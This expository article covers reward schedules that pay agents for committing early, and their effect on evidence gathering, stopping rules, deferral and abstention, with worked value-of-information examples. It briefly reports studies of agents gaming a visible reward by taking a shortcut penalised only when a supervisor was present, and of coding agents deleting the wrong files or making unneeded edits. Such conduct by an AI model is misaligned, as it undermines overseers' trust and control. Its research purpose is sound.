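# Rewards that pay more for acting early, and their effect on gathering evidence, deferring and abstaining

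## What it means to reward an agent for acting early

Some artificial agents choose when to act as well as what to do. A question-answering program can search for one more document before it answers, and a program that monitors a patient's vital signs can raise the alarm now or look at another hour of readings. Designers who want such an agent to be quick often train it with a larger reward for reaching the same correct result sooner. The size of that bonus affects how much evidence the agent collects before it acts, and how often it hands a case to a person or declines to answer.

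### Agents, rewards and hidden facts

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, one after another. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action based on everything it has observed so far. When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next output a probability. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the reward is a number that scores the attempt.

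Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. The agent attempts many episodes, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes choices from high-scoring episodes more likely and those from low-scoring episodes less likely. Over many rounds, the policy should approach the one with the highest expected reward, which is the average over all the tasks and chance events it may face. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, has the model attempt the same problem several times and credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average. The agent is never shown the right action, so it learns what speed and accuracy are worth only from the rewards for actions it has tried.

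*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives a small example of the choice between acting early and gathering evidence. A coding agent must answer a question about a data file, such as which user has the highest score. It sees the file's name but not which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations, or whether a header row needs skipping. These are hidden facts, meaning features of the task that the agent cannot see at the start but that determine whether it succeeds. The agent can run a quick test that reveals one of them, or it can guess the format, write code and look at the output. Giving an answer ends the episode. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer earns 1, multiplied by one factor for each test and by another for each run of the code. If both factors are 0.9, an agent that runs its code once and answers correctly earns 0.9, while one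 that first tests one feature of the file earns 0.81. Whether the test is worth losing 0.09 depends on how likely the guess was to fail without it.

A reward schedule determines how the reward for an outcome depends on when the agent commits. The early-commitment premium is the extra reward for committing now instead of one step later with the same result. The simplest schedules multiply the reward by a fixed discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies such a schedule to a model's own reasoning. A controller can stop the reasoning at checkpoint t, and it earns γ^t if the action chosen at that point matches the one that the full reasoning would have produced. The premium at checkpoint t is then (1 − γ)γ^t. With γ = 0.95, each further step of reasoning reduces the available reward by 5%.

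### The moves open to the agent

An agent commits when it gives an answer or takes an action that ends the episode or that nobody can undo. Deleting a file without a backup is a commitment even if the agent keeps working afterwards. Coding agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that overstep their task, sometimes deleted the wrong file without first checking which other files depended on it.

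Gathering means taking a step in order to obtain evidence, such as running a test, searching or asking a question. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, borrow the term "epistemic action" from cognitive science for such steps. In their example, turning one face of a Rubik's Cube changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube in the hand changes only what the solver can see. They note that an action's purpose is not visible in the action itself, so a reader cannot tell from a log of tool calls alone that an agent was gathering. They also include committing at once, which uses no further resources, among the options an agent should compare, because the evidence may already be good enough.

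An agent waits when it postpones commitment while evidence arrives by itself. The program in *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), for example, follows a conversation turn by turn and decides when to warn that the conversation is heading for failure. At each turn, the program can only continue or stop. An agent that waits or gathers evidence needs a stopping rule for deciding when it has enough to commit.

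Deferring means handing the decision to a person or another system, while abstaining means ending the episode without an answer. In research on "learning to defer", the fallback is usually a human expert, and the method models how well that expert performs, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains. Abstaining requires no such model. In selective prediction, a form of abstention described in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system incurs a stated penalty for rejecting a case. Sometimes abstaining is the only right choice. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents given reports of bugs that had already been fixed still edited the code in 35 to 65% of cases.

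An agent that asks a person a question and then makes the decision itself is gathering evidence. The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) charges one fee when the agent submits the question and another when the human replies, and delay costs build up while the task is idle.

Published work uses "defer" to mean either postponing a decision or handing it over. In *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it means postponing a decision to a later stage, when a better forecast has come in but some options have expired. For example, a shop that waits to restock until it knows what customers want may find that its cheaper supplier has stopped taking orders. Ding and colleagues likewise write of a model that can "defer commitment" and look something up first. From here on, "defer" means only handing a decision over. Postponing a decision is called "waiting", or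 "gathering" if the agent does something in the meantime to learn more.

### Why designers pay for speed

Delay cost is what the agent, or the people it serves, lose when the agent commits later. The most ordinary delay cost is the computing bill. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) calculates this bill for search agents by adding the price of the text the model reads and writes to the price of each search or page visit. Delay can also harm people directly. A patient may get worse during another round of tests, or a rival bidder may buy the house while the buyer's agent is still comparing prices.

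*Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) studies models that can reason while the user is still talking. Rewarding only the final answer encourages the model to leave all its thinking until the user has finished, so the user has to wait for a reply. Rewarding only low delay can produce premature answers and empty thoughts. The paper therefore rewards both the final answer and low delay.

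In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) trace the discounting of later rewards in biology, economics and machine learning to three origins: plain impatience, the risk that the reward will disappear (as with the worsening patient and the rival bidder), and changes in the standard of value itself, such as inflation. They argue that taking less now is rational when the risk is high. They also observe that RL mostly treats the discount factor as a setting chosen for computational convenience. An agent trained that way is impatient by design, and the extra reward it gets for committing early may not correspond to any loss that delay would cause.

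### When acting early is premature

An action is premature if the agent commits to it when more evidence would have been worth getting, given the true losses from delay and error. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before, and a commitment is premature if that value exceeded the loss from getting the evidence. The true losses are those that fall on the designer and the people the agent serves, and the reward may not reflect them accurately. If we judged timing by the reward itself, an agent that had learned to exploit an inaccurate reward schedule would count as acting at exactly the right time.

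An agent's reward can differ widely from what its designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models moved through small grid worlds for a visible reward, while a hidden score measured what the experimenters wanted. Models found the short path across a tile that brought punishment only when a supervisor was present. In one set of runs, the visible reward improved while the hidden score stayed near zero.

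Acting early is often right, given the actual consequences of delay and error. Suppose an analyst is using the file-reading agent to look through a folder of files whose names reveal their format, and would see at once if a column looked wrong. The agent does well to skip the tests, because they would waste time. But if the agent's answer goes into a report that nobody checks, and a test takes a second, answering without testing is premature unless the agent is nearly certain of the format.

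Gathering evidence for too long is also an error. One task in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) offers 14 candidates and charges for inspecting each. The candidate the agent eventually chose, worth 93.29, was leading after the first few inspections. Before training, the agent still inspected all 14, paid 134 and finished at −40.71. After training, it stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and finished at 66.29 with the same choice.

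Under this definition, whether a commitment is premature depends on what the agent could have known at the time, whatever the result. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, describe an agent looking for an object under one of four cups. After it lifts two and finds nothing, the object is equally likely to be under either of the remaining two, and lifting one more would show which with little effort. Guessing at that point is premature even if the guess is right. A reward based only on the final answer and discounted for time still gives the lucky guess as much as an equally quick answer based on evidence.

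Researchers often prefer definitions that a program can check. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) counts an edit as premature if the agent made it before examining the relevant evidence, such as other code that calls the function being edited. In most of their tasks, Sin and colleagues count an answer as premature if the exact probability of the best answer, given what the agent has seen, was below 0.95. Neither test takes into account what is lost by waiting. A threshold of 0.95 suits puzzles in which looking again has little downside, but it would also classify a doctor's decision as premature if the doctor acted at 0.9 because the patient could not wait.

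Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, come closer to the cost-based definition, reserving "premature commitment" for early settling that prevents useful revision. They compared a model's internal states across repeated runs of the same question. Similar states went with stable behaviour, but the similarity did little to distinguish questions the model got right from those it got confidently wrong. Settling early therefore does not prove that the model is wrong. A short search does not prove error either. The search agent in *KARL* (2026) learned through RL to stop once further queries added little, and some of its answers rested on partial evidence. Calling those stops premature would require estimating the value of the missing evidence, which is the main practical drawback of the cost-based definition.

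### Three causes of premature action

Suppose the coding agent keeps running code on files whose format it should have tested first. The reward may penalise testing so heavily that skipping the test scores higher. The agent may be sure, without good reason, that the file uses commas. Or training may have produced a poor policy even though the reward favoured testing and the agent had reason to doubt the format. These causes need different remedies, so diagnosis should come before any change to the reward. For example, reducing the penalty for testing won't help if the agent is already sure of the format.

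A schedule rewards speed too much when the extra reward for committing early exceeds the actual harm from delay. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small language model earned 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and lost 0.005 for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote, so 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a correct answer. After 50 training steps, its average response on a set of school-level problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the same formula, its average reward had risen from about 0.15 to about 0.21. The training had raised the reward as intended, but the penalty per token was too large.

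Such a penalty can look harmless for a while. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a recommendation model that generates queries, and compares training for quality alone with training that also penalizes length regardless of quality. With the length penalty, quality at first reached 72.8% with a median of 6 tokens of reasoning, close to the 73.2% that the other run finally reached with 62. Further training then cut the share of cases with any written reasoning from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality fell to 64.8%, just below where it had started. A uniform penalty on searches carries a similar risk, although reasoning at length differs from gathering outside evidence. Questions vary in how much searching they need, so the penalty can suppress necessary searches along with redundant ones (*SAAS*, 2026).

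An agent that misjudges its own uncertainty can act too early even when the reward for acting early exactly matches the value of the time saved. When Ding and colleagues asked a language model to state its confidence on questions about obscure facts, its expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model answered only about 23% of such questions correctly without looking anything up, so most of that gap must be overconfidence. Agents also misread evidence. Sin and colleagues had vision-language models list, before every action, which answers were still possible. On the tabletop tasks, when the evidence left several answers open, the untrained models listed only one 13 to 44% of the time.

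Training can also fail to find the best policy that the schedule allows. In the same experiments, a program that computed the exact probabilities solved 97.5% of the games in one benchmark and all of those in another, so high rewards were possible. Yet RL on the final answer left the models less accurate on average than before training, by 1.0 percentage point with GRPO and by 5.1 with PPO, an older algorithm. The models could do better, since accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average when Sin and colleagues instead scored each step against the exact probabilities.

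This is partly because RL can reinforce a good action only after the action has been tried and has succeeded. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures a hammer is more likely to work. Where the models' original training data showed that switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 RL runs learned it. The runs kept rewarding the key, and the small probability of choosing the hammer fell by a quarter to a half. With four or eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs did learn the switch at the 1-in-232 level. The same mechanism should apply to an agent that almost never tests a file before running its code, although switching tools is not the same as gathering evidence. RL also doesn't favour haste in itself. Where the switch was common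 enough in the data, the same training taught models to keep using the key when one failure proved little and to switch when the evidence favoured it.

Sometimes an agent's judgement is sound but its action does not follow from it. Sin and colleagues examined turns where the evidence was insufficient and the untrained models had just written that several answers remained possible. The models still committed to an answer 3 to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the task. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar gap in a bandit problem, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in those cases it took the best-looking option among those already tried 58% of the time and the optimal one 21% of the time.

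Any of this can happen while the average reward rises. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on bandit problems and found that the models earned more reward but became more likely to stop exploring too soon, and occasionally had disastrous episodes. Training can also make an agent too cautious. In the file-reading task, Ding and colleagues found that ordinary RL produced an agent that tested before first running its code, whatever the penalty for testing.

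## Working out whether more evidence is worth the delay

Whether a commitment was premature depends on what the missing evidence was worth. A designer can calculate this value from the probability of each possible state of the world, the accuracy of the evidence and the reward for each outcome. The calculation is simple for one test and one decision, but it gets harder when the agent can test repeatedly, because a test that is worthless alone may be worth running as the first of two.

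### The value of one test

Suppose the file-reading agent must decide whether a file separates its columns with commas or semicolons. Seventy percent of files like this one use commas. The agent can commit now or test one line of the file first. The test identifies the right separator 90% of the time, whether it is a comma or a semicolon. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. If the agent commits now, it should choose commas, which gives an expected reward of 0.7.

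If the agent runs the test, there are four possible combinations of state and result, with these probabilities:

| | Test points to commas | Test points to semicolons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File uses commas | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| File uses semicolons | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

After a result for commas, the probability of commas is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. After a result for semicolons, the probability of semicolons is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.794. The agent does best to follow the test in both cases, so it is right with probability 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90. The value of information is therefore 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. No evidence about this file could be worth more than 0.30, since a perfect test would raise the expected reward only to 1. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out quantities of this kind for statisticians in 1961, and in 1966 Ronald Howard treated them as the most that a decision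 maker should pay for the evidence.

The agent should therefore test if the reward schedule deducts a fixed amount of less than 0.20 for doing so. If the schedule multiplies the reward by γ instead, the agent should test when 0.9γ is greater than 0.7, or γ is above 0.778. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that RL researchers often interpret γ as the chance that the task continues for another step. On that reading, the agent should test unless the opportunity has more than a 22.2% chance of disappearing while it tests.

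The same calculation shows how a reward schedule can make an agent act too early. Suppose the designer sets γ at 0.75, but the delay reduces the value of a correct answer by only 1%. The agent will skip the test, because acting now is worth 0.70 and testing first is worth 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. With γ at 0.99, which matches the actual loss, testing first would be worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891.

### The price of a wrong answer

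So far a wrong answer has earned nothing. If it instead incurs a penalty c, committing now is worth 0.7 − 0.3c, and testing first is worth 0.9 − 0.1c before any discount. The penalty lowers the value of committing now three times as fast as the value of testing first, so it makes testing more attractive.

| Penalty for an error | Best value without testing | Value after testing, undiscounted | Test if γ exceeds | Test if a fixed charge is below |
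|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.778 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.143 | 0.60 |
| 3, with free abstention | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 3, committing now has an expected value of −0.2, so an agent that can abstain and get 0 would rather do that. The break-even confidence at this penalty is 0.75, and even the less convincing test result leaves the agent at 0.794, so it is confident enough to answer after either result. Testing therefore has an expected value of 0.6γ, which is better than abstaining for any positive γ.

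These thresholds apply when the schedule discounts penalties as well as rewards. If it penalizes a late error as much as an early one, the threshold for a penalty of 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.556, and the threshold for a penalty of 3 with free abstention rises from 0 to 0.143. The designer has to decide whether γ multiplies the whole score or only the positive part.

Discounting the penalty can also give an agent that cannot abstain a reason to delay, even if it learns nothing by waiting. With a penalty of 3, its expected score for committing now is −0.2, and one idle step raises it to −0.2γ. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general rule that an agent should put off a loss for as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. If that is always true, the agent puts the loss off forever, which they compare to runaway debt.

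### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

In the example, testing had value before we counted the delay. I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that, for an ideal reasoner, free evidence never has negative value. The table of four probabilities shows why. An agent that commits now must choose one row whatever the test would have shown, so choosing commas gets it 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70. An agent that tests first can take the larger entry in each column, which gets it 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90. Choosing column by column can never give a smaller total than the best single row. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the general rule that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

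The idea is older than Good's paper. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms found a version in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) points to another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The two totals are equal when no result would change the agent's choice. If the test were right only 65% of the time, commas would still be the better answer after a result for semicolons, because the entry for commas would be 0.245 and the entry for semicolons 0.195. In this example, a test adds nothing to the expected reward until its accuracy passes 70%, and each percentage point after that adds 0.01. So an agent with a weak search tool may be right never to use it, and a small improvement to the tool may change nothing. Radner and Stiglitz (1984) pointed out that the value of information need not show diminishing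 returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout.

David Blackwell concluded in 1951 that one test is at least as good as another under every possible reward exactly when the second is equivalent to a noisier copy of the first. A test that is right 80% of the time is equivalent to the 90% test with one result in eight reversed at random, so no reward could make it the better test. Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. For example, a test might never mistake a semicolon file for a comma file but wrongly indicate semicolons for 40% of comma files. Under the original reward, it raises accuracy to 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the 90% test. With a penalty of 20 for wrong answers and none for abstaining, it is worth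 0.42 and the 90% test is worth 0.03, because its comma results are always right. Changing the penalty may therefore change which evidence the agent should gather, as well as how much.

Skyrms spells out several conditions that Good's theorem depends on, including that gathering the evidence must not change the state of the world or the actions open to the agent. His example of a failure comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. A coding agent makes the same mistake if it tests a payment script by running it on live accounts.

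The agent must also update its beliefs correctly, choose the best action afterwards, and know in advance that it will do both. Language models often fail to do this. Sin and colleagues saw models commit to an answer just after writing that several remained possible. Suppose an agent believes that a test is 90% accurate when it is 60% accurate. It follows the test and is right 60% of the time, when it would have been right 70% of the time without it. Even with no penalty for gathering the evidence, using it lowers the agent's average reward by 0.10. Rewarding such an agent for gathering more would make it perform worse until someone corrected its view of the test.

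Schwarz thinks the theorem is false as usually stated, and offers four counterexamples. In one, learning the villain's name spoils a crime novel, so the knowledge itself changes what reading the novel is worth. In another, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether it expected the agent to look out of the window before choosing. Skyrms had argued that the proof still works if the states describe what each action would cause, but Schwarz finds this unconvincing. Most tasks for search or coding agents involve nothing like the predictor, but something similar could arise in bargaining, where a seller might raise the price after noticing that a buyer's agent has made another inquiry. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem also does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability, under the plausible existing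 decision rules.

The world can also change while the agent gathers evidence. Suppose that, with probability s, some process switches the file's format while the test runs. An agent that follows the test is then right with probability 0.9 − 0.8s. If s is above 0.25, testing first is worse than committing now, even with no discount. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) studies this problem with examples such as a naval unit tracking a submarine that moves every day. Each extra day gives the unit another observation, but the submarine also moves again. If the unit's initial belief matches the long-run pattern of the submarine's movements, extra days of tracking never lower the best achievable chance of finding it. In one case with four locations, that chance is 0.40 with no observations, 0.489 with one and 0.500 with two, and more observations don't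 raise it further. If the unit's initial belief differs from the long-run pattern, its chance of success can fall with every extra day.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

A simple stopping rule is to commit when the next test costs more than it is worth. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, describe this as the usual shortcut in medical expert systems, because the number of possible test sequences grows exponentially. They call it "myopic" because it assumes at each step that the next test will be the last.

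The rule can fail in the comma example. Suppose the agent has run one test, which pointed to commas and raised their probability from 0.7 to 0.955, and suppose further tests on other lines make independent errors. If a second test points to semicolons, the two results cancel and the probability returns to 0.7, so the agent still answers commas. If it points to commas, the agent gives the same answer with more confidence. The second test cannot change the decision, so taken alone it has no value.

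Two more tests can change the agent's answer. If both point to semicolons, which happens with probability 0.046, the probability of commas falls to 0.206 and the agent should switch to semicolons. Switching raises its overall chance of being right from 0.955 to 0.982. An agent that looks only one step ahead never gets this gain, however small the penalty for testing.

Whether the mistake matters depends on how much delay reduces the reward. If the agent must commit to both tests in advance, they are worth running only when γ is above 0.986. If it can skip the second test when the first agrees with what it already believes, the threshold drops to 0.975. With no limit on the number of tests, the threshold is about 0.970. At γ = 0.95, the one-step rule therefore reaches the right decision at this point, but for the wrong reason. The error matters most when gathering evidence barely reduces the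 reward.

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives a case in which the one-step rule gathers no evidence. An agent must choose between an item known to be worth 1 and another whose value is uncertain, with an average of 0. Measurements of the uncertain item are noisy, so a single one is very unlikely to justify switching and isn't worth its small cost. The value per measurement rises up to three measurements and then falls. An agent that considers one measurement at a time therefore keeps the known item without measuring the other.

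In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) trace the problem to the lack of diminishing returns, because an agent may need several observations before it changes its action. Where returns do diminish, choosing the most useful observation at each step is guaranteed to achieve about 63% of the best possible result, but that guarantee does not cover the value of information for a decision. A related difficulty arises when an agent has a fixed number of measurements and many similar options. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell found that it is often better to ignore some options completely than to measure all of them a little.

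Looking one step ahead is sometimes enough. The university lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* prove that, under some technical conditions, this rule is optimal if a test that isn't worth running now can never become worth running later. The comma example doesn't meet that requirement, because a second result for semicolons would make a third test worth 0.20. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which looking only one step ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease.

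Their own remedy modestly extends the shortcut. If no single test is worth its cost, the program ranks the tests and calculates the value of the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the program recommends the first test in the ranking and repeats the calculation once the result is known. The method doesn't consider every sequence, but it would find the missing 0.027 in the comma example.

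### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a stopping rule for repeated tests in the 1940s. It lets an investigator choose how much risk of each kind of error to accept, then collect cases until the evidence is strong enough (Wald, 1945, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action*).

After each observation, the investigator calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the other is true. In the comma example, let the numerator be the probability if the file uses semicolons. Each result then multiplies the ratio by 9 if it favors semicolons and divides it by 9 if it favors commas. Let α be the acceptable chance of answering semicolons for a comma file, and β the acceptable chance of the opposite error. Wald's approximate upper and lower thresholds are (1 − β)/α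 and β/(1 − α). The agent answers semicolons once the ratio reaches the upper threshold, answers commas once it falls to the lower one, and otherwise tests again.

If both error rates are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. One result moves the ratio only to 9 or 1/9, so the agent has to continue until one answer is two results ahead. The ratio is then 81 or 1/81, and the actual error rate is 1.2%, lower than the 5% requested because each result changes the ratio by a factor of 9. The agent runs 2.44 tests on average. An agent that always runs three tests and follows the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The sequential rule makes fewer errors with fewer tests on average because it runs extra tests only on files whose first results conflict. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no rule with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

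Wald's thresholds don't depend on the prior probability or the reward. *Sequential Decisions* gives a version that accounts for both. If each observation reduces the reward by the same amount, the best rule is to stop when the probability of one hypothesis rises above one fixed threshold or falls below another. A constant γ also leads to fixed thresholds, because each further step multiplies everything the agent can still earn by the same factor. A premium that changes over time would move the thresholds.

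With a prior of 0.7 and γ = 0.9, the best rule in the comma example is to answer commas as soon as results for commas are one ahead, but to answer semicolons only when results for semicolons are two ahead. The agent then runs 1.47 tests on average and is right 95.9% of the time, compared with 93.6% if it always ran two tests. Its expected discounted reward is 0.824, compared with 0.81 for a single test and 0.70 for answering at once.

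The same notes consider evidence that either settles the question or reveals nothing. Suppose each search has a half chance of finding the file's documentation and reduces the reward by 0.05. An agent that must fix the number of searches in advance does best with two, for an expected reward of 0.825. An agent that searches until it succeeds expects 0.90. After five empty searches, its beliefs and prospects are the same as at the start, so it should search again, although there is no limit to how much reward it might lose. This assumes that a failed search reveals nothing about whether the next will succeed. In practice, a run of empty searches suggests that the document doesn't exist, and then stopping may be right. If the possible searches differ in how much they reduce the reward and how likely they are to help, the agent also has to choose their order. This is known as the Pandora's box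 problem, and it comes up again in connection with search agents.

### Comparing growth with discounting

Tannira and Bettencourt show that in many timing problems, an agent should wait while the reward it could collect has a higher proportional growth rate than the schedule's proportional discount rate, and act when the two rates become equal. For a constant γ, the discount rate is −ln γ per step, or about 5.1% when γ is 0.95. If a reward grows in proportion to elapsed time and the discount rate is 5% per step, the best time to collect it is step 20, when its growth rate has also fallen to 5%.

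In the comma example, the growing quantity is the agent's chance of being right. The table below covers an agent that decides in advance how many tests to run.

| Tests planned | Chance of being right | Growth since previous row | Expected reward at γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 25.1% | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 3.9% | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 3.8% | 0.887 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.0% | 0.869 |

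The agent should plan three tests at γ = 0.97, where the discount rate is 3.0%, but only one at γ = 0.95. The first growth figure also matches the earlier threshold, since a discount rate of 25.1% corresponds to γ = 0.778.

The growth rate can dip below the discount rate and then recover. This happens after a first result for commas, when the next test adds nothing but the one after it does. An agent that stops at the first dip repeats the one-step mistake. To avoid this, it has to compare totals over several steps. The rule also assumes a positive expected reward, because a proportional growth rate means little when the expected reward starts at zero or below. With a penalty of 3, for instance, the designer has to compare the expected rewards themselves.

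Tannira and Bettencourt also conclude that only the difference between the two rates determines when to act, so slow growth in the reward has the same effect as heavy discounting. An observer who sees an agent commit early therefore cannot tell from the timing alone whether the agent is impatient or expects little from more evidence. This makes it harder to distinguish an excessive early-commitment premium from a misjudgement of uncertainty, the first two causes of premature action described earlier.

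### When the agent can use the evidence again

The comma test helps with one answer, but evidence is worth more when the agent can use it in many later decisions. Tannira and Bettencourt work this out for a simple bandit problem. A safe option gives a known reward every time. A risky option gives a reward of 1 every time if it is good and 0 if it is bad, so one try reveals which it is.

Suppose the safe option gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and the risky one has a 0.3 chance of giving 1 per step and otherwise gives 0. Trying the risky option once gives up 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in expected reward. With probability 0.3, the agent learns that it gives 0.4 more than the safe one, so the information is worth an expected 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 at every later step. The return is 0.12/0.3, or 40% per step, so trying the risky option is worthwhile when 1.4γ > 1, or γ > 0.714.

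The result depends on being able to use the discovery many times. Even without discounting, one later choice would gain back only 0.12 of the 0.3 given up by exploring, so the agent needs at least three later choices to come out ahead. If training treats every task as a separate episode, the reward may omit this benefit. A patient agent with a long future should explore even when the safe option looks much better. At γ = 0.9, trying the risky option once is worthwhile for any safe payoff below 0.811, although the risky option's expected payoff is only 0.3. The break-even value of 0.811 is the risky option's Gittins index.

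Real trials are noisier than that, and an organization often has to settle on one option by a certain date. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, study an agent that can try K options during the first N of T rounds and must then use a single option for the rest. The rewards may change when the agent commits, in a way it knows in advance. One of their examples is a web platform testing page designs before the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, after which designs that intruded on privacy would carry legal costs. They measure regret, the expected reward the agent loses compared with someone who knew the best option for each phase from the start.

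Their results concern the worst case and leave out constants and logarithmic factors. When the trial is short, regret grows like T√(K/N), because N noisy observations spread over K options leave an error of about √(K/N) in the estimate of each, and the agent may then lose that much reward in every remaining round. Making the trial four times as long therefore halves the regret. For 8 options and a million rounds, the formula gives 40,000 for a trial of 5,000 rounds and 20,000 for a trial of 20,000.

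This pattern continues until N reaches about K^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is 20,000 rounds in the example. Around that point, the reward the agent might sacrifice by experimenting is as large as the loss from choosing badly afterwards. In longer trials, regret follows K^(1/3)(T − N)^(2/3). When the trial takes nearly all the rounds, regret settles at √(KT), the usual rate for a bandit problem with no commitment. With half the million rounds available for the trial, the formula for longer trials gives a regret of about 12,600. If the rewards do not change at commitment, regret is about 4,000, because the agent can learn about the future while choosing what pays best now.

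Jiang and colleagues reach these rates with an algorithm that fixes in advance how much of the trial to reserve for the commitment decision. During that part, it tries every option still in contention and drops those that fall clearly behind. It spends the rest of the trial on the options that do best under the current rewards. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the worst-case rates, so adjusting the reserved share as results come in wouldn't improve them, though it might still help on easier problems.

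In this model an outside event sets N, so the formulas show how much regret a deadline adds, rather than when an agent should choose to stop. They can still help a designer decide whether to push for an earlier commitment. In the short-trial range, halving the trial raises worst-case regret by about 41%, so the time saved has to be worth at least that much. The trial must also reveal something about rewards after the commitment. If it shows only current payoffs, and nothing connects those to later ones, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds after commitment, and a longer trial doesn't prevent this.

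## Choosing how the reward changes with time

The comma example has so far used a fixed charge or a constant discount factor. A designer can also give a bonus for early success, set a deadline or give a prize to whichever agent answers first. Two schedules can reduce the reward by the same amount for the first test but by very different amounts for the tenth. A schedule meant to make an agent act sooner can also cause it to delay.

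### Five schedules and their stopping rules

In the example, one test raises the agent's chance of being right from 70% to 90%. The table shows how strong each schedule must be before guessing has a higher expected reward than testing first. The bonus has two rows because this threshold depends on whether the answer must be correct to earn it.

| Schedule | Guessing beats one test when | Where the pressure falls |
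|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per test | the charge is above 0.20 | equally on every step |
| Discount factor γ | γ is below 0.778 | in proportion to what the agent expects to earn |
| Bonus for a correct answer before any test | the bonus is above 0.286 | on the first step only |
| Bonus for any answer before any test | the bonus is above 0.20 | on the first step only |
| Deadline | the test would end after the deadline | on the last step only |
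| Prize for the first answer, if correct | a rival has more than a 22.2% chance of answering during the test | on every step, depending on the rival |

A fixed charge and a discount factor differ most on hard questions. Suppose the agent has no idea of the answer and each search has a 1% chance of finding it. With a charge of 0.05, every search loses 0.04 on average, so the agent should not start. With γ = 0.95, searching until it succeeds has an expected reward of 0.16, so the agent should keep searching, which takes 100 searches on average. Discounting barely restrains an agent with poor prospects because the agent has little expected reward to lose by waiting. A charge suits cases where every search costs the designer the same amount of money, and a discount factor suits cases where a correct answer loses a share of its value as it gets older.

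If the designer raises the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10, a charge of 0.20 becomes a tenth as large relative to the reward, but a discount factor still reduces the reward by the same proportion.

A bonus b for an early correct answer makes guessing worth 0.7(1 + b), which exceeds 0.9 when b is above 0.286. If the schedule gives the bonus for any early answer, right or wrong, guessing is worth 0.7 + b, which exceeds 0.9 when b is above 0.20. The gap between these thresholds widens as the agent becomes less certain. At even odds, the agent does better by guessing once the bonus exceeds 0.80 for correct answers only, or 0.40 for any answer. Designers can create the second, more dangerous schedule by accident if they add a separate speed score to an accuracy score, because the speed score also rewards fast wrong answers.

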